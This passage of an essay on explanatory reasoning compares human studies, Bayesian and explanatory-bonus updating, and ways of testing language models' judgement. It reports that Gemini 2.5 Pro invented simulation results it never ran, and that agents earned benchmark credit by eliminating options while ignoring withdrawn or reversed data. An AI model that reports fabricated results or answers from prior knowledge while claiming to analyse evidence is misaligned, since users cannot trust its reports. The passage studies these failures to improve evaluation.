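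This result could reflect probability rather than simplicity, because having one disease is usually more probable than having two. If each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, independently of the others, only about three aliens have both Morad's and Humel (50 × 50 / 750). In the next experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how common each disease was and varied the numbers. If 268 aliens have one of these two diseases and 280 have the other, about 100 have both, which makes having both twice as probable as having Tritchet's syndrome.

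The students took account of the frequencies, but they also favoured the simpler explanation, as if multiplying its odds by about four. For example, odds of 1 to 2 for the simpler explanation would become 4 to 2, or 67 per cent.

| Odds, one disease to two | Probability of one disease | With a fourfold head start | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
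| 2 to 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Each row comes from only 18 students, so the fit is rough, and the head start could be anywhere from about two to six. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) describes a similar pattern in another study of alien diseases. People in that study valued how well an explanation described the data and subtracted the same penalty for elaborateness whatever the data were.

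The simpler explanation's advantage nearly disappeared when Lombrozo gave participants the number they would otherwise have had to calculate. At odds of 2 to 3, a new group also read that about 73 aliens had both lesser diseases. Only 17 per cent of them chose Tritchet's syndrome, the simpler explanation, compared with 61 per cent before. Asking for the "most likely" explanation without giving this number had a much smaller effect, and 46 per cent still chose the simpler one. People seem to rely on simplicity when they don't have the probability.

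This gives a useful standard for models. Preferring the one-disease explanation is reasonable when nobody has said how common the diseases are. A model that still chooses it after reading that 50 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome and 73 have the other two diseases favours simplicity over the evidence. Whether an explanatory virtue should ever count for more than the probabilities allow is a separate dispute.

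Lombrozo's experiments also suggest some precautions. About half the students justified their choice by probability, including some who had chosen the less probable explanation, so asking a model for its reasons can't replace varying the probabilities. In an earlier study by Lagnado, 20 computer science students each saw the problem with several sets of probabilities, and most chose according to the probabilities. Seeing several versions may have revealed the purpose of the test, so a tester should give a model each version in a new conversation. Lombrozo varied the order of the options and the names of the diseases, but the two-disease option was always longer, and a test of models would need to correct this.

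Human preferences among explanations vary, so a model has no single preference to match. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults, who strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when two causes together produced one effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested computer-generated explanations about ship patrols and weather on 123 online participants and five experts. Satisfaction depended on how consistently the causes fitted together. The researchers concluded that an explanation's simplicity matters less than whether it gives the kind of causal information the person needs.

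### Scope that nobody has observed

Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, studied *latent scope*, the number of as yet unobserved effects that a hypothesis would explain. In one of their problems, a spell called Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but we don't know whether he has spots or bumps.

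If the two spells always have their effects, either one would certainly have caused the lumps. If they are also equally common, their posterior probabilities are equal, and there is no reason to prefer either. Yet 72 per cent of answers named Delimenta, the narrower explanation, and only 7 per cent named Homorula. The rest named neither. Another group, who were told that the spells were equally common and had to pick one, chose the narrower one 80 per cent of the time. The participants had understood the task, because on control problems that only the broader spell could explain, 95 per cent of answers in the first group named it.

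The preference may not be a mistake. Stephan (2023) ran six experiments with 2,200 participants and found that the preference depended on the wording of the question and on whether people thought the missing effect would have been easy to notice. If Daryl had bumps, somebody would probably have seen them, so the fact that no one mentions bumps is some evidence against Homorula. Stephan found fallacious reasoning in only a fraction of cases. In *The latent scope bias*, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) maintain that the bias is robust. In one of the original experiments, the unknown effects were blood test results that had not come back from the laboratory. The missing results were therefore not evidence against the broader explanation, but people still rated the narrower one as more likely.

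The laboratory version would make a good test for language models because the correct response is to have no preference. If the tester randomises the names and the order, a model that goes by probability should either call it a tie or choose each explanation about half the time. Control problems would show whether a model calls every problem a tie. A model might have learned the human bias from human text, or the opposite bias, since so many books praise theories of broad scope.

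No one appears to have published results from testing a recent language model on either the alien diseases or the latent-scope problems. A new test should change the stories as well as the names, because both papers are freely available online and a model trained on them may reproduce the students' answers.

### Whether LLM judges reward quality

An LLM judge that grades explanations also has to prefer them for the right qualities, and it may mistakenly reward length or fluency. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that training favours what people find compelling, and that argument applies to judges as much as to the models they grade. If both favour polished prose, the judge's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

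There is little direct evidence about which qualities models prefer in explanations. In Dalal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing as a judge, and its judgements had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgements, compared with 0.64 for IBE-Eval. These results show that an old model judged explanations poorly, but not which qualities it rewarded.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, though it does not study grading. A judge model read an explanation of another model's behaviour and predicted what that model would do. Rewriting the most influential piece of evidence as fluent prose improved the predictions very slightly, while presenting the most influential sentence in a fixed template helped substantially more. Fluency therefore helped little when the judge had to use the explanation to make predictions. Grading alone does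 not provide this check, so it may be safer to have judges make predictions from explanations where possible.

Preferring a longer explanation is sometimes reasonable. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who explains her tan by saying that she was in Rome. She needn't add that it was sunny, because her listener, Bob, can work that out. If that took him some effort, the fuller explanation would be better for him. To test a judge for length bias, we should therefore pad explanations with words that add nothing, such as a restatement of the question.

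The matched-pair design can also test whether a judge prefers explanations for the right qualities. The tester writes a sound and a flawed explanation of the same evidence, makes a plain and a padded version of each, and has the judge compare them in both orders. A judge that prefers the padded, flawed explanation to the plain, sound one is rewarding length. The flaw should be one that careful readers agree on, such as a step that contradicts the evidence.

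Comparing a judge's overall verdicts with people's would not be enough to reveal the problem, because a judge could agree with people more often than chance without considering what the hypotheses explain. On Sun and Saparov's three-way choices, a rule based only on length agreed with the annotators 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

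## Testing explanatory judgement against probability theory

Lombrozo's students favoured the one-disease explanation more than the stated frequencies alone would support. Philosophers disagree about whether explanatory quality should ever move a probability away from what Bayes' rule gives. If it never should, the students were wrong, and a language model that answered as they did would be wrong too. If it sometimes should, a tester who counts every departure from Bayes' rule as an error will penalise some good reasoning.

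A small version of the kitchen case helps to compare the positions. The tenant knows that either a house-mate had a snack or a neighbour came in for breakfast, and gives each a prior of 0.5. A snack leaves the milk carton empty six times in ten, and a neighbour's breakfast does so three times in ten. The carton is empty. Bayes' rule gives the snack a posterior of

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

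### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, imagines a Bayesian called Peter who meets a travelling preacher. The preacher persuades Peter to give extra probability to whichever hypothesis best explains what he has seen, on top of what Bayes' rule already gives it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, states a rule of this kind exactly:

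P′(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ, E)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ, E)]

P is the probability before the evidence E and P′ the probability after it. The hypotheses must exclude one another and cover every possibility. The term f is the explanatory bonus, a fixed amount c for the best explanation and zero for the rest, and setting c to zero gives Bayes' rule again. If the snack is the better explanation of the empty carton and c is 0.1, its posterior rises to

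(0.30 + 0.10) / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Van Fraassen objects that a bookmaker who knows about the bonus can take money from its user without risk. The argument goes back to David Lewis and assumes that people will buy or sell a bet at whatever price their probabilities make fair. In the carton case the bookmaker needs three bets:

1. Before anyone looks at the carton, the tenant sells the bookmaker a ticket for $66.67 that pays $100 if there was a snack. If the carton turns out not to be empty, the sale is off and the tenant returns the money.
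2. At the same time, the tenant pays $2.73 for a ticket that pays $6.06 if the carton is empty.
3. If the carton is empty, the tenant buys back the $100 ticket for $72.73, which is now the fair price by the tenant's lights.

If the carton is empty, the tenant loses $6.06 on the $100 ticket and collects $6.06 on the other ticket, which cost $2.73, so the tenant is down $2.73 overall. If the carton isn't empty, the tenant also loses $2.73. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A tenant who followed Bayes' rule would pay only $66.67 in the third step, and the bookmaker would have no guaranteed profit.

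Van Fraassen doesn't think Bayesians lose anything by refusing the bonus. He considers someone who sees dirty dishes and comes to believe that somebody has eaten. On his account, this person makes no inference to an explanation, because the probability that someone had eaten, given dirty dishes, was already high.

Douven has two replies to the betting argument. One is that the loss comes from combining the bonus with a particular policy for accepting bets. A tenant who looks ahead to the third bet can refuse the first two. The other is that a foreseeable loss may be worth accepting in return for a benefit, which in this case is supposed to be speed, just as people knowingly pay for restaurant meals because they get something for the money.

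### Speed against accuracy

Douven simulated a coin whose chance of landing heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with all eleven values equally probable at the start. After each toss, one updating rule gave a bonus of 0.05 to the value closest to the share of heads so far. In 1,000 runs of 500 tosses for each value, this rule generally raised the probability of the true value above 90 per cent sooner than Bayes' rule did. With a coin that always landed heads, it did so nine tosses sooner.

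But the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis early on. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the bonus goes to the wrong value. Douven measured inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a reasoner's probabilities and the truth (1 for the true hypothesis, 0 for the others). The bonus rule had the worse average score for most coins, though the differences were not statistically significant.

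Which matters more depends on the situation, so Douven also simulated an intensive-care unit. Patients became more likely to die as time passed, the right treatment helped them and a wrong one harmed them. Each doctor received one test result at a time and treated the patient once the probability of some hypothesis passed 90 per cent. Of 200 doctors, 50 used Bayes' rule and the rest used one of three rules that reward explanation. After every 100 patients, the half of the doctors with the best survival rates were kept and copied to replace the others. Over 100 generations, the doctors using Bayes' rule consistently disappeared. The most successful doctors used the rule given above, with an average bonus of about 0.01. Initial bonuses ranged from 0 to 0.25, and the number of doctors using this rule fell sharply at first, probably because the larger bonuses led to more deaths.

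A reviewer of Douven's *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that these simulations involve explanation. A 0.3 chance of heads is no simpler or wider in scope than a 0.4 chance, so the eleven hypotheses differ only in how well they fit the tosses, and Bayes' rule already takes account of fit. According to the reviewer, the bonus only makes its user reach the 90 per cent threshold sooner, and a Bayesian who acted at a lower threshold would do just as well.

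The two aren't quite equivalent. If a coin lands heads once in thirty tosses, the hypothesis closest to that frequency is that it never lands heads, so the rule as stated would reward a hypothesis that the one head has refuted. Every doctor in the simulation had the same threshold, so Douven's result doesn't show that Bayesians who could act sooner would have died out.

Other Bayesians argue from accuracy rather than from bets. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that a reasoner who plans how to respond to each possible piece of evidence will expect Bayes' rule to give the most accurate results. *Accuracy and explanation* (2020), a blog post on Douven's work, extends the proof to any finite series of updates. Douven answers that expected accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. In another set of coin simulations, the bonus rule was more accurate than Bayes' rule more often than it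 was less accurate. Its advantage was usually small, but when it went wrong, it was very inaccurate.

The post's preferred argument doesn't rely on expectations. For anyone who plans to use the bonus, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule is more accurate in total however the world turns out. This is a strong result, but because the priors differ, it doesn't show that a reasoner who kept the same prior and dropped the bonus would always do better.

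Bayes' rule seems the better standard for a language model whose probabilities other people will use, even if Douven is right about the doctors. Users in a hurry can lower their own threshold for acting, say from 90 per cent to 80, but they can't recover the original probability once a bonus of unknown size has been added to it.

### Explanation as a source of probabilities

Most philosophers who want to keep both IBE and Bayes' rule reject the bonus. Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations help people arrive at the priors and likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. The tenant in the carton example was given these numbers, but a real tenant has no records of neighbours' breakfasts, and may judge the visit improbable because the visitor would need a spare key and would have to behave oddly. On this view, IBE helps limited reasoners approximate Bayes' rule. If this is right, people should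 rely on simplicity when they lack the probabilities and stop when they have them, which is close to what Lombrozo found.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty in turning Lipton's view into advice. Bayesians commonly allow any priors that obey the probability axioms, so someone who cares nothing for explanation might happen to give good explanations even higher priors than Lipton's followers do, and it isn't clear what that person should change. Testing language models has the same problem, because a high prior for a good explanation doesn't show why the model assigned it.

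Jonathan Weisberg proposes a stricter role for explanation, in which it helps fix the one correct set of priors. An old principle holds that rival hypotheses should get equal priors unless there is a reason to favour one of them, but the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the culprit was either a house-mate or an outsider, the outsider gets one half, but listing the three house-mates separately reduces that to one quarter. Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations favour some divisions over others, and that we can average over those that remain. As the encyclopedia notes, nobody has said how to calculate the weights for that average. The list of divisions may also be short only because we overlooked the rest, which is the bad-lot problem again.

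Checking the virtues one at a time is easier. Cabrera shows that fit with background knowledge raises a hypothesis's prior almost by definition. Needing fewer extra assumptions also makes a hypothesis more probable, other things being equal, because each extra assumption could be false. But in *Can there be a bayesian explanationism?* he argues that some of the virtues usually listed are "informational virtues", which make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable. A test that rewarded a model for giving a hypothesis a higher probability for every listed virtue would therefore reward some mistakes.

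### Whether explaining adds evidence

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that once we have the probabilities, the fact that a hypothesis would explain the evidence adds nothing. If X is the statement that H would explain E, were both true, their claim is that

P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

If we know what share of lung cancer patients have smoked, for example, we know the probability that a given patient smoked. Learning that smoking would explain the cancer doesn't raise that probability.

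Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that explanation can make a probability more stable. For example, two people might both give a 50 per cent chance that the next ball from an urn will be blue. One has only seen equal numbers of blue and red so far, while the other knows a physical reason why the urn must hold equal numbers. A run of blue balls should change the first person's estimate of the urn's contents much more than the second's. This seems right, but it does not refute Roche and Sober's equation, because both people started with the same probability. A follower of Lipton can instead answer that the equation applies only once we know P(H | E), which we seldom do outside medicine and gambling.

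One complication is that some philosophers define explanatory goodness by the probabilities themselves. Schupbach and Jan Sprenger measure the power of H to explain E as

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when E doesn't change the probability of H. In the carton example, the snack explanation has a probability of 0.67 if the carton is empty and 0.36 if it isn't, so its explanatory power is 0.30/1.03, or about 0.29. The neighbour explanation scores about −0.31 because an empty carton makes it less probable.

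Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, used this and similar measures to study how people change their minds. The data came from interviews that Schupbach held with 26 people. Each saw two urns, one with 30 black balls and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, kept the choice hidden and drew ten balls. After every draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the balls so far and estimated the probability that the chosen urn was the first one. The exact posterior probability accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in their estimates. Adding their ratings of the explanations raised this to 90 per cent.

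So the ratings carried information about people's estimates that the exact posterior did not. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that people could have been rating how plausible each urn felt, without thinking about explanatory virtues, and nobody asked them for their reasons.

Douven and Schupbach then replaced the ratings with calculated values of explanatory power, and these also improved the predictions. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculated values come from the same probabilities as the exact posterior and may only have captured participants' regular tendency to overshoot or undershoot it. Random error could also cause such departures. In *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?*, Douven examines a proposal of this kind by Costello and Watts and finds that it can't account for the urn results.

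### Estimating a model's bonus

Douven's rule can be run backwards. If a model gives the best explanation a probability of p, its bonus is

c = [p × P(E) − P(H) × P(E | H)] / (1 − p)

In the carton example P(E) is 0.45 and P(H) × P(E | H) is 0.30, so different answers imply these bonuses:

| Stated probability of the snack | Implied bonus |
|---|---|
| 65% | −0.02 |
| 67% | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.05 |
| 73% | 0.11 |
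| 75% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.30 |

A model that tends to give round numbers might answer 70 or 75 per cent, and its apparent bonus would be three times as large at 75 as at 70. The tester therefore needs to use many problems, collect several answers to each, and fit a single value of c to all of them.

We also can't compare the size of the bonus across different kinds of problem. In an example from *Accuracy and explanation*, a coin from Douven's set lands heads five times in ten. Bayes' rule gives a 27 per cent probability that the coin is fair, and a bonus of 0.1 raises this above 97 per cent. Any particular sequence of ten tosses is so improbable that the bonus is much larger than the other terms in the sum. If we describe the same evidence as "five heads in ten, in some order", Bayes' rule still gives 27 per cent, but the rule with the bonus now gives 67 per cent. It is safer to report the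 factor by which the odds change. In the carton example, a bonus of 0.1 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 2.67 to 1, a factor of 1.33. Lombrozo's students multiplied their odds by about four.

A positive bonus still doesn't show that the model cares about explanation, because a model that overreacts to all evidence looks the same. Such a model might raise the likelihood ratio to some power k:

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]ᵏ

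With k = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With k at about 1.4, the snack gets 73 per cent, the same as with the bonus. Changing the likelihoods would distinguish these two formulas, but some other form of overreaction could also fit the new answers. So a tester has to hold the probabilities fixed and change which hypothesis explains the evidence.

The carton story can be rewritten for this purpose. Every version states the same long-run rates, 60 per cent for snacks and 30 per cent for the neighbour. In one version the house-mates drink milk with their snacks, while the neighbour takes coffee black and the carton is sometimes empty anyway. In another the neighbour drinks the milk. The house-mates never touch it, but they tend to snack on the night before the milk delivery, when the carton is often empty already. A third version replaces the stories with two coded categories, so that neither hypothesis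 explains anything. The three kinds of reasoner would then give the snack these probabilities:

| Reasoner | Snack explains the carton | Neither explains it | Neighbour explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Adds a bonus of 0.1 | 73% | 67% | 55% |
| Overreacts to evidence | 73% | 73% | 73% |

If a model does both, the middle column would show the overreaction and the gap between the outer columns would show the bonus. The wording has to make clear that the rates are settled facts, because if a model treats them as estimates from a small sample, a good mechanism is a legitimate reason to adjust them.

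This design works only for virtues such as mechanism, which can change while the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities fully determine explanatory power in Schupbach and Sprenger's sense, so the design can't vary it separately.

### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models update their probabilities. They began by asking whether the models' stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that no bookmaker could build a Dutch book from them. The questions concerned future events, and there were ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

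- An event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat 55 per cent.
- A narrower event shouldn't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Gemini gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of holding at least 70 per cent of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80 per cent chance of holding at least 75 per cent of it.
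- Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Gemini put the chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3 per cent, and the chance that the toll would "reach four figures" at 10.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, violation rates were above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma-4-31B.

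The high figure overstates the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any mismatch between two conversations, even a single point, and the models' outputs were partly random. At least one pair of questions wasn't equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But random variation of a few points wouldn't explain another of Gemini's pairs, 35 per cent for a blockade of Taiwan and 88 per cent for no blockade. A tester who collects priors in one conversation and posteriors in another should expect some incoherence unrelated to explanation.

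#### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues then compared the models' updates with exact Bayesian ones in two settings. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. The exact probability of a "yes" isn't known for every animal, so they used the model's own judgements as the likelihoods and checked whether its later probabilities followed from them. This measures only consistency, so a model that wrongly gave a high probability to bats laying eggs could still get a perfect score.

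Their other setting, ProteinWorld, has correct answers. A program generates a set of proteins, gives each one a statistical profile of hidden attributes, and provides experiments that reveal something about those attributes. The model receives the list of proteins, the prior for each, all the formulas and the experimental results, and must state the posterior. The main tests used eight proteins, six experiments and 40 runs.

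They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P is the exact posterior and Q is the model's:

D = Σ P(h) × ln [P(h) / Q(h)]

This measure is zero when the two agree and becomes very large when a model assigns almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still viable. Filbry and colleagues wanted that property because a scientist who rules out the truth too early is worse off than one who keeps a false hypothesis for too long.

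Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly in both settings. After a full set of questions or experiments, the models gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than did an exact Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. In one small example with four proteins, the exact posterior was 96.7 per cent for one protein and 3.3 per cent for another. Gemma-4-31B ranked the two correctly but gave them 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, an underreaction, so the implied bonus would be negative.

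With written reasoning, the same model gave 96.7 and 3.3. It wrote out the likelihood for each protein, multiplied by the prior and divided by the total. The reasoning models came close to the exact posterior throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit. They also tended to keep checking a correct result for thousands of words. In Twenty Questions, reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

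In the harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the likelihoods and the usual method is to estimate them by running a simulation many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. Since it couldn't run any code, it described the simulation it would have run and then reported made-up results. When the instructions told it not to simulate, it approximated too crudely and ruled out two live hypotheses. Once it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation. These are its answers to one problem:

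| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Exact posterior (by simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

On these figures, the divergence is about 1.1 for the invented simulation and about 4.9 for the answer with two zeros. Filbry and colleagues count each zero as one in a million to keep the sum finite. With code, the divergence is practically zero. Not every model invents results. Gemma-4-31B detected that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the strongest current models probably do at least as well with the right tools.

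### When nobody supplies the numbers

ProteinWorld shows that models can do the calculation, but it can't show whether they judge explanations well, because the prompt supplies all the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and the true protein is always on the list. Lipton holds that people need explanatory judgement when they lack those numbers, and a model that has them can follow Bayes' rule perfectly without it. ProteinWorld also couldn't detect an explanatory bonus because, as the reviewer complained about Douven's coins, one hypothesis explains the data better than another only by fitting them better.

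Researchers usually have to propose the hypotheses themselves, then guess how probable each one was beforehand and how strongly it predicts the data. Twenty Questions is closer to this situation because the model supplies both the animals and the likelihoods. But the test checks only whether the model's probabilities agree with one another, so a model can pass by correctly combining bad priors and likelihoods.

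A tester could instead use cases with good records and withhold the records from the model. Hospital data, for example, can show how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom. The model would state a prior for each disease, a likelihood for the symptoms and a posterior, and the tester could check each against the records. The tester could also describe the same disease as one cause or as a chain of three, to see whether apparent simplicity changes the model's prior and, if so, whether it brings the prior closer to the recorded frequency. This comparison isn't possible for a new scientific hypothesis, which has no recorded frequency.

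## Checking that the answer depends on the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked an AI agent which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human tendon. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5, could write and run code, and had a file showing how active each gene was in each cell. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct answer, PECAM1, from the file. The agent reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

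The agent could do this because the other three options are well-known markers of other kinds of cell. Woodward would accept elimination as a method, but it works only if the right answer is on the list, which a multiple-choice test usually guarantees but research doesn't. The benchmark was meant to measure whether agents can find things out from data, but this agent got credit for knowing some cell biology.

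### Why one run cannot settle the matter

When the same agent had the complete file, it did a careful analysis and again answered PECAM1. Nothing in that run would tell a reader whether the analysis had produced the answer. Zhang and Li prove that no grader can find this out from a single run. Let τ be the record of everything the agent did, a its answer and c\* the answer in the key. A grader is then any rule M(τ, a, c\*) that turns these into a score. The proof goes as follows:

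1. Take any run on evidence E, with record τ and answer a.
2. Imagine two agents that both produce exactly this record and this answer when they receive E.
3. Let them differ only on edited data. When the edited data support another option, one agent switches to it and the other still answers a.
4. A grader that sees only the run on E gets the same inputs from both agents, so it must give them the same score.
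5. Only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence, so the score can't show whether an answer does.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of "depends" used here, which concerns how the agent would have answered if the evidence had been different. It is still very general, since it applies equally to an expert who reads every line of the record and a program that compares the answer with a key. But it shows only that neither can be certain the answer depends on the evidence. An agent could write a careful analysis even though it would have ignored contrary data, but such agents might be rare. A tester has to change the data to find out how rare they are.

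### Editing the data and running the agent again

Zhang and Li's procedure has five steps, which the PECAM1 question illustrates:

1. **Fix a reference statistic before running anything.** For each of the four genes, they take its average activity in endothelial cells and subtract its average activity in all other cells. The data support the gene with the largest difference.
2. **Make three edited versions of the data.** One preserves the evidence and only shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the samples. Another withdraws it by deleting PECAM1. The last reverses it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 looks like the endothelial marker.
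3. **Verify each edit.** They recalculate the statistic on every file. It should still pick PECAM1 in the shuffled version, be impossible to calculate for PECAM1 in the second, and pick PAX7 in the third.
4. **Remove traces of the editing.** During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file. All versions, including the original, therefore pass through the same program, which rewrites them in one format.
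5. **Run the same agent on every version.** Each run starts afresh with the same prompt and no access to the web. A further run gives the agent the question and some background but no data.

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) is the share of cases in which the agent answers correctly and also changes its response as it should when the evidence is withdrawn or reversed. If E₋ is the data with the evidence withdrawn, Eᵣ the reversed data and c′ the answer that the reversed data support, then

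EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c\* and (a(E₋) ≠ a(E) or flag(E₋)) and a(Eᵣ) = c′ ]

Here a(E) is the agent's answer on data E, and flag(E₋) means the agent states that E₋ does not support an answer. In a stricter version, the agent must state this, and changing its answer is not enough.

Six agents made 16 sets of runs on the PECAM1 question and answered correctly on the original data in all 16. After the deletion, they still answered PECAM1 in every set, but in three sets, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent also said the data were insufficient to determine the answer. After the swap, the agents switched to PAX7 in those three sets and two others, and kept PECAM1 in the other eleven. Accuracy on this question is therefore 16 out of 16, and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16.

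### How much of the accuracy survived

The questions come from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies of single cells. A simple statistic could decide only 22 of them from the data, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. This left 18. They added four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, to which evidence-grounded accuracy doesn't apply. Each model answered every question three times. These are the results on the 18 questions:

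| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Average of the Claude models | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |

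Shuffling the data changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent on the same file, so chance does not explain the low figures in the last column. But the figures are rough because there were only 18 questions. The 95 per cent interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39 to 80 per cent.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under the strict version of this measure, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

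Much of the trouble with withdrawn evidence comes from the answer format. In 35 per cent of the runs with evidence withdrawn, the Claude agents stated that the data were insufficient, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the official answer because they had to choose something. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57 per cent of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact.

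Reversed evidence is the harder test because the data do support an answer. To find out why agents ignored it, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in the files and in the questions. PECAM1 might become something like G21386. The Claude models' results changed as follows:

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
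| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The models could evidently analyse the data, but with real names they often relied on what they already knew. One comparison fits this explanation less well, because agents followed reversed evidence in 62 per cent of runs where they had known the answer without data and in 57 per cent of the others. Knowing the answer therefore did not make them less likely to follow the evidence. The experiment with coded names is the more direct test because it changes the model's knowledge and keeps the evidence the same.

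Coded names helped less when the evidence was missing. Agents checked the three genes they could find, saw that none fitted, and chose the fourth by elimination.

### Graders that reward the wrong run

Zhang and Li also tested the graders. They took pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the data and one that didn't, and calculated how often each grader would score the first higher. A good grader should come close to 100 per cent. The figure for the benchmark's own score was 11 per cent, which is unsurprising because it compares answers with a key that the reversal made out of date. A benchmark would not normally reverse its data and keep the same key.

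The LLM judges' results are more worrying. The judges read a condensed record of the analysis, so they could have given credit to an agent that analysed the file correctly and reported what was in it. Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge preferred the run that followed the data only 12 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol 10 per cent. Both had the official answer and marked against it. The figures rose to 83 and 73 per cent when the prompt added that matching the official answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. This suggests the judges could recognise a well-supported answer but had to be told to look for one. Even with this prompt, they gave some credit for answers that the withdrawn data did not support.

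On the synthetic problems, the grader failed in another way. One problem asks how much stronger a DNA loop is in one group of samples than in another. The true difference is 2.40, and Opus estimated 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the groups, Opus estimated −1.87. The estimate had changed exactly as the evidence did, but both estimates were outside the permitted margin of error, so Opus scored zero both times, the same as an agent that had ignored the swap.

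### When it is right to distrust the data

Coherence with background knowledge is one of the explanatory virtues. Biologists have good reason to believe that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and a biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked them instead would suspect that the file was wrong. It seems odd to penalize a model for the same suspicion. The wording of the question adds to the problem, because the model has to say which marker "was used" in the tendon study, and editing the file doesn't change which marker the biologists used.

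Probability theory supports the objection. Suppose that an agent is 99.9 per cent sure of PECAM1 and gives PAX7 the other 0.1 per cent. It thinks that one file in a hundred is faulty in a way that would make PAX7 look like the marker. If PAX7 really were the marker, the file would show this nine times in ten. The file then points to PAX7, and the posterior probability of PECAM1 is

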